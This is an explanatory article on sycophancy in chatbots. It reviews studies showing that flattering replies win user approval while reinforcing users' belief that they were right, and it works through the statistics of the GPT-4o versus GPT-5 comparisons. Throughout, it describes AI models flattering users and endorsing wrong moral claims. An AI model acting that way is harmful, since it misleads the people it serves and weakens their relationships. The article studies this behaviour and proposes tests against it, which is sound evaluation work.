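The win rates leave out pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable. A lead is the share of all pairs, including these, in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

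Overall, people's preference for agreement looks modest and often sensible. Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs support this, since people split about evenly between the more and less agreeable answers. The exception is Arena, where answers had a large lead when they endorsed a moral claim the grader considered wrong, such as a user's claim to have treated a friend fairly. The size of that lead is uncertain. The paper shows results for groups of more than 100 cases, and a group near that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The agreeable answers may also have come from better models. But Arena's visitors often write about their own lives, whereas HH-RLHF's crowd workers only imagined being the user, and people may be less willing to hear that they were wrong when the conflict is their own.

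*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) tested this directly. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised the writer. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Each person encountered only one kind of chatbot, as in an A/B test.

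| Effect of the supportive chatbot | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

Participants described the supportive chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one, so asking users whether its advice was fair would not have exposed the flattery.

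In the experiment with real conflicts, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Few people would enjoy using such a chatbot and no developer would release it, so the experiment is a limited guide to comparing real versions. Part of the difference may come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from flattery making them stubborn. The researchers also didn't establish who was right in these conflicts, so some people who refused to apologise may have been right to refuse. The imagined conflicts are better on this point, because Reddit users had already judged the writer to be at fault.

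### Whether liking an answer predicts a later benefit

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison and followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The researchers made the neutral one by using a second request to the model to remove any validating language.

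People rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one throughout the three weeks. Its users felt better and more understood after the conversations, and their sense of being understood grew over time. But on later measures, they felt no better understood by other people than the neutral group did, showed no more intellectual humility, and did not differ in emotional well-being. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

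The difference in satisfaction is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be more satisfied about 44% of the time. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure in a study with many outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated. The finding that immediate liking did not predict later benefit is more secure, because the sycophantic chatbot scored higher on helpfulness and mood but not on any of the later measures.

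The study also casts doubt on long-term satisfaction as a remedy. People who rated their chatbot after three weeks still preferred the sycophantic one, so a developer would have reached the same conclusion by waiting to ask. Waiting helps only if developers then ask about something other than the chatbot, such as whether the advice worked or how the user gets on with the other person.

A separate experiment within the same project suggests that the choice of comparison chatbot matters. It involved 1,099 people and used a neutral chatbot for comparison. Users who had a single sycophantic conversation did not blame the other person more, and they were no less able to see that person's side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result strengthens the suspicion that their critical chatbot produced part of the effect.

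Longer studies exist, but they don't compare versions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It linked sustained companionship use to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But lonely people may also turn to chatbots because their lives are getting worse, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for losing 63% of the sample. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier found that the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That is a reason not to count every extra daily visit as a success, though it doesn't show that use caused the harm either.

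### When users should get their way

Users' preferences deserve weight even when an expert disapproves of them. Someone who has just lost a parent may want sympathy and no advice, and a chatbot that gives them that isn't failing. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was the most useful. Adults may reasonably choose those real benefits. But the other 45.4% chose differently, so a developer that gave everyone the most popular style would also override the preferences of a large minority.

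Expert testers can be wrong too. They are few, they know the old version well, and they may mistake an unfamiliar tone for a fault. The April case is famous because their unease was justified, whereas nobody publishes a postmortem when testers dislike a harmless update. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. When they are uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is only 28%. That is too low to block an update automatically, but it is seven times the 4% chance when they aren't uneasy, and enough to justify a closer look.

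A developer who overrides users needs a criterion that someone outside the testing team could apply. A tester's sense that a version "feels off" justifies investigating, but stopping a release requires a specific finding, such as that the version praises plans that will probably lose the user money. The criterion should also allow warm replies. Isley and colleagues found that people liked replies that showed understanding while still telling the user they were in the wrong, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between a pleasant answer and an honest one.

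### Deciding before the votes come in

For a known harm, the developer can set a test that blocks the release regardless of the votes. Sharma and colleagues used a simple test for sycophancy: they asked a model to comment on the same argument or poem several times, adding that the user wrote it, likes it or dislikes it. If the model's assessment is more favorable when the user likes the text and less favorable when the user dislikes it, that is evidence of sycophancy, because the text hasn't changed.

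Another approach is to collect claims that deserve correction and count how often each version fails to correct them. The test should also include valid claims, or a model could pass by contradicting everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 such prompts, though with fewer kinds of claim. Comparing close versions requires a set of about that size. If the old version wrongly agrees on 10% of prompts and the developer wants to rule out a rise to 12%, the test needs about 3,500 prompts to give an equally good update an 80% chance of passing. It would need somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same prompts.

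The developer should run these tests with memory switched on if users will have it. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The pass mark should be a fixed limit rather than the previous version's score, since that version may be another GG.

Measuring delayed outcomes takes longer but doesn't require an enormous number of people. Detecting a difference as large as the one in social satisfaction takes about 390 people per version, or about 465 if people drop out at the same rate as in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. A developer that can't wait three weeks can release the update and keep a random group of users on the old version, as long as it is prepared to reverse the release. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in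 the moment".

Neither kind of test will cover a fault that nobody has thought of, so the developer also needs a rule for when users prefer a version that testers are uneasy about. The developer should write this rule before seeing the A/B results, when nobody yet has a winning version to defend. A workable rule might have four steps.

1. The testers save the prompts and answers that worried them and describe the fault in a sentence.
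2. Blinded raters look for that fault in a random sample of real conversations from both versions.
3. If the fault is more common than a limit set in advance, the old version stays, however many votes the new one has won.
4. If the check is inconclusive, the developer extends the test for a fixed period and names the person who will then decide.

The check in the second step can be quick. If unearned praise appeared in 5% of the old version's answers and 15% of the new one's, checking 200 answers from each would reveal the difference more than 90% of the time. OpenAI could have done this in April 2025 with conversations from its A/B test.

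The person who decides should not also be responsible for increasing use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Someone with that target has a strong reason to believe a favourable A/B test. The developer should also record what happened after each warning, including when no problem followed. After twenty updates, it would have some evidence of how far to trust its testers.

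## A worked comparison: GPT-4o against GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, less than four months after the sycophantic April update, OpenAI made GPT-5 the model behind ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. Complaints quickly filled Reddit. Users called the new model cold and robotic, and one post calling the change a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025). He later said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on was a mistake.

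The backlash shows that many people were unhappy, but not that GPT-5's answers were worse. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so that post received about one upvote for every 70,000 of them. People also complained about different losses. Some missed a companion, while others had built their work around a particular model, such as the older reasoning model o3. One user quoted by VentureBeat mourned GPT-4.5, not GPT-4o. The blogger thezvi adds in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the name and the hype had raised expectations that GPT-5 didn't meet.

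### Surge AI's blinded study

In *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy*, Nick Heiner of Surge AI described a more careful test. The company recruited 490 paid, vetted evaluators, who held 850 conversations. In each one, the evaluator wrote a personal prompt, such as a request for sensitive advice, a complaint about a bad day or casual conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both answered under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", which were randomly assigned each time. The evaluator rated each model on 13 points, including tone, length and sycophancy, gave written reasons, and chose the better answer overall. The work took 750 hours, or about 53 minutes per conversation, so careless clicking was probably rare.

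GPT-4o won 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI describes a seven-point preference scale with "About the same" in the middle, but its appendix lists eight options. The middle two are "Unsure or A is negligibly better" and "Unsure or B is negligibly better", which were probably merged to give seven. If so, the 9% includes some conversations in which the rater leaned slightly towards one model.

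Surge AI sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers, so it benefits when a study shows that human judgements matter. It paid for this study itself and did not work with any developer. Its commercial interest is a reason to check the conclusion drawn from the votes, though not to doubt the votes themselves.

### Is 48% to 43% a clear preference?

According to the study's results section, evaluators "slightly preferred" GPT-4o, but the conclusion describes this as a "clear preference". Readers can check the stronger claim against the published percentages.

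1. Subtract the shares. GPT-4o's lead is 0.48 − 0.43 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.
2. Calculate the standard error of the lead, counting each tie as zero:

   √((0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²)/850) = 0.0327, or about 3.3 points.

3. Calculate the 95% interval. It is 5 ± 1.96 × 3.27, which runs from −1.4 to +11.4 points.
4. Divide the lead by its standard error, which gives 1.53. If people liked the two models equally, a lead this large for one or the other would occur about 13% of the time.

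The interval includes zero, so the data don't establish a preference. Because the published figures are rounded, the lead could be as large as 6 points (48.5% to 42.5%), but chance would still produce a lead that large about 7% of the time.

Some evaluators gave more than one of the 850 verdicts, but the average was only 1.7 each, so clustering probably matters little. If the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.05 and everyone gave a similar number, the interval widens by only about 2%.

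When ties are excluded, GPT-5's win rate was 47.3%, with an interval from 43.7% to 50.8%. Although the interval includes 50%, the result should not reassure OpenAI, because GPT-5 would also fail a non-inferiority test with a limit of 47%.

The study was too small to reliably detect a difference of this size. If GPT-4o's true lead is the one Surge AI measured, a test with 850 conversations would have only about a one-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,850 conversations, which at 53 minutes each is more than 2,500 hours of work.

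The sycophancy result is much stronger. Evaluators flagged at least some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's (roughly 76 and 17 answers). The 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 9 percentage points, and the difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing all 13 ratings. The result also agrees with OpenAI's own measurements. But people often miss flattery, so the true rates may be higher for both models.

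A taste for obvious flattery doesn't explain most of GPT-4o's wins either. It won 48% of the conversations, and evaluators flagged its answers as sycophantic in only 9%, so it won at least 39% of the conversations without being flagged.

### Which GPT-5?

The study compared chatgpt-4o-latest with gpt-5-chat-latest, and Surge AI used OpenAI's API to access both models. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of its launch announcement. Smaller "mini" models took over when a user reached a usage limit. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

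The router failed for part of launch day, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Someone who complained that evening may have received bad answers and wrongly blamed the model for them. Even when the router worked, the quality of the answers could vary. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that a request to "GPT-5" might reach one of the best available models or one of the worst, and that this could change within a conversation.

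Testing through the API avoids these faults, so the study compares the two chat models better but tells us less about ChatGPT as people used it in August 2025. It also leaves out whatever ChatGPT had remembered about its users, which may have been part of what they missed.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* shows how much it can matter which version of GPT-5 is compared. The leaderboard uses blind votes from the company's own chat app. After an adjustment for style, 22 entries had these ranks.

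| Version of GPT-5 | Rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat, without reasoning | 1 |
| Reasoning model, low effort | 14 |
| Reasoning model, medium effort | 19 |
| Reasoning model, high effort | 21 |

GPT-4o wasn't on the list, so these ranks can't settle the dispute. But two people could easily reach opposite verdicts on "GPT-5" if one compared GPT-4o with the top version and the other compared it with the bottom one. When Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts to compare models, the reasoning version at its default, medium effort won only 31% of 80 decided comparisons with GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model. The low ranks therefore didn't result only from interrupting people in the middle of a chat to ask for a vote.

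Another problem is that the model names may not refer to fixed models. As Willison explains, chatgpt-4o-latest is an alias for the model that ChatGPT uses, so OpenAI can change what it refers to. The name gpt-5-chat-latest suggests that it is an alias too. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer within about two weeks of the launch, so conversations from before and after that change may have involved two different models under one name. An evaluator who uses aliases therefore needs to publish the dates of the conversations.

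### Prompts and raters

The prompts suited the dispute, which was mainly about personality, but Surge AI deliberately left out science and advanced reasoning. The result therefore can't show whether GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o for someone who used ChatGPT to debug software. It also can't show how often an average user would have preferred either model, because the study didn't weight its topics by how often they occur in real use.

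The evaluators wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted and were competent to judge whether they got it. One wanted practical advice about dating and disliked GPT-4o's reassurance that "you're worthy of love, just as you are". Another wanted connection and thought GPT-4o had noticed a vulnerability that GPT-5 missed. Surge AI itself called GPT-4o's dating advice terrible, but that is a judgement about the user's interests, which a preference vote cannot confirm.

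Paid evaluators who spend an hour with an unlabelled model poorly represent someone who has confided in GPT-4o for a year. The study measures whether people liked the new answers, but it provides little evidence of how much losing a familiar companion hurts users. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed an A/B test in which some existing users kept GPT-4o.

A nearly even split may also mean that two groups of people had strong and opposite tastes, or that most people liked either model depending on the topic. Evaluators had fewer than two conversations each on average, so it's hard to distinguish these possibilities. In the first case, a developer would do better to let people choose a personality, and in the second, to build a model that adapts better to each request.

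### Blinding and style

Some evaluators probably recognised the models even though the names were hidden. GPT-4o wrote casually and used emoji freely, while GPT-5 often ended with an offer beginning "If you like, I can". By the time of the study, people were joking and arguing about these differences online, and an evaluator who had followed the discussion could have guessed which model was which. The study's appendix includes no question asking evaluators to guess the models' identities. Recognition could have helped GPT-4o if evaluators sympathised with the campaign to save it, or hurt it if they had read about its flattery.

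Evaluators also based much of their judgment on style. They praised GPT-4o's human-sounding phrases and disliked bulleted lists in conversations where they wanted someone to listen. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, people overwhelmingly preferred lists and similar structure, so the same formatting can help an answer on one kind of prompt and hurt it on another. Evaluators flagged more than half of both models' answers for sounding robotic, but GPT-4o did better. GPT-5 did better at follow-up questions, and some evaluators felt GPT-4o was trying to end the conversation.

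Adjusting for all of this would be a mistake if the question is whether people enjoyed talking to GPT-5, because tone is part of that experience. But OpenAI also needed to know whether the problem lay in the advice or only in the wording. To find out, an evaluator could rewrite GPT-5's answers in a warmer, more casual style without changing the advice, and have new raters compare them with GPT-4o's. If GPT-5 then won, a new system prompt might be enough. OpenAI took a similar approach, promising a warmer GPT-5 and introducing four preset personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd.

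### What Arena's voters preferred

In launch week, GPT-5 led Arena's text leaderboard, according to Android Central's *GPT-5 vs. Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The leaderboard lists GPT-5 Chat and a reasoning version separately, and the leader was probably the reasoning version, so its rank may not directly answer the complaints. The lead was gone by mid-October, when LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed GPT-4o at 1,440 points overall and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort at 1,437.

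The closest pair to the models in the Surge AI study is GPT-5 Chat and the 26 March version of GPT-4o. Their October ranks are below, with the categories in the site's usual order.

| Category | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Hard prompts | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maths | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Creative writing | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Instruction following | 7 | 8 | 8 |
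| Longer queries | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Multi-turn conversations | 1 | 3 | 8 |

On hard prompts, Arena gave GPT-4o a score of 1,448 ± 6 from 15,050 votes and GPT-5 Chat a score of 1,445 ± 7 from 9,661. If the errors are independent, the 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points. GPT-4o's expected result against GPT-5 Chat is therefore 50.4%, with a range of roughly 49% to 52%. A large difference between the two on hard prompts is unlikely.

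The overall ranking is more favourable to GPT-4o. At the time, a model's rank on Arena was one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. GPT-5 Chat ranked 10th, so nine models were clearly ahead of it. GPT-4o was almost certainly one of them, because it had one of the highest scores and its 40,052 votes gave it one of the narrower intervals.

GPT-4o's lead was statistically significant but not necessarily large. Scaling the margins of error on hard prompts to the larger number of votes overall suggests about ±4 points for each model, in which case the gap was at least 8 points. An 8-point gap gives GPT-4o an expected score of 51.2%, and a 20-point gap only 52.9%. The Surge AI study's result is compatible with a lead of this size, since GPT-4o scores 52.5% there if a tie counts as half a win. Because the two models were so close on hard prompts,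 GPT-4o's advantage probably came mostly from easier requests.

Arena's result also has weaknesses. It compares the two models mainly by how each did against other models, and people had been voting on GPT-4o for months before GPT-5 existed. The scores are probably adjusted for length and formatting but not for warmth or emoji. The order had not changed by 22 November 2026, when Arena ranked GPT-4o 101st, GPT-5 at high effort 113th and GPT-5 Chat 126th out of 427. But much of the later ranking is based on the same votes, so it adds little new evidence.

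### The blind-voting website

An anonymous developer, known on X as @flowersslop, built a site where anyone could compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 Chat. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better answer in each, and then learned which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported more than 213,000 views in about a week. A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

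The developer took blinding more seriously than many professional evaluators do. He or she used the same system message to instruct both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". But this also removed some of the differences people were arguing about. Users who missed GPT-4o's long, expressive replies could not find them on the site, and users who preferred GPT-5's short answers might not prefer its normal ones.

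The shared results are also self-selected, since people chose whether to visit the site and whether to post. Someone who had loudly defended GPT-4o and then picked GPT-5 might well be surprised enough to share the result.

A single visitor's result also means little, because someone with no preference who votes in all five rounds has a 37.5% chance of favouring one model by at least four to one. The developer could have published the totals from every completed session, which would at least have removed the bias from visitors choosing whether to post their results. The reported majority for GPT-5 is too weak as evidence to count against the Surge AI study or Arena.

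### Where GPT-5 was worse and where it was better

No single verdict fits all these uses, since the evidence points in different directions and some of it concerns different models.

| Use | Main evidence | Did GPT-5 regress? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice, venting and casual conversation | GPT-5 Chat won 47.3% of decided comparisons in the Surge AI study | Possibly, but the study was too small to show it |
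| Everyday requests in general | GPT-5 Chat ranked below GPT-4o on LMArena | Probably, slightly, in what voters preferred |
| Hard prompts without reasoning | A 3-point gap on Arena | No sign of a large change |
| Maths and coding with reasoning | First place in maths on LMArena, and better coding results | No, it improved |
| Avoiding flattery | Flagged in 2% of answers instead of 9% | No, it improved |
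| ChatGPT on launch day | Altman's account of the router failure | Probably for some requests, but nobody measured it against GPT-4o |

The coding evidence comes from automatic tests rather than votes. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on a benchmark of real-world programming tasks and GPT-4o scored 30.8%. A gain that large matters much more to a programmer than a small preference for GPT-4o's manner, but only if the router sends their request to the reasoning model.

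The evidence therefore gives some support to users who called GPT-5 a step back, but only for everyday conversation, not for the claim that it was worse at everything. Restoring GPT-4o was sensible even without a clear winner, because in the Surge AI study either model alone would have given evaluators the answer they liked less in more than 40% of conversations.

### The report an evaluator should have published

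Using only the information in the Surge AI study, an evaluator could have written this:

In 850 blinded conversations, 490 paid evaluators wrote their own prompts for advice, venting and casual conversation, and showed no statistically significant preference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat. GPT-4o won 48%, GPT-5 Chat won 43%, and 9% were ties. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's 5-point lead, −1.4 to +11.4, is too wide to establish a regression or rule out a serious one, even before allowing for people who took part more than once. Evaluators flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5 Chat's, a difference too large to put down to chance. They flagged more than half of each model's answers as robotic, though GPT-4o did better. The study did not test science or advanced reasoning, or measure the effect of losing a familiar model. Both models answered through OpenAI's API, without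 ChatGPT's router or its reasoning model, so the results may not match what ChatGPT users experienced. Evaluators may have recognised the models' styles despite the blinding, and the study did not equalise length, formatting or tone. The company that ran and paid for it sells human evaluation to AI developers.

The evaluator should add the dates of the conversations, since both model names were aliases, and the exact wording of the preference scale, with the number of votes for each option. The report should also give the results for each topic, with their own intervals, because a lead in venting and a deficit in practical advice could cancel out in the total. If the evaluator also published the votes, with an anonymous code for each participant, others could correct for repeat participants instead of guessing the size of the correction.
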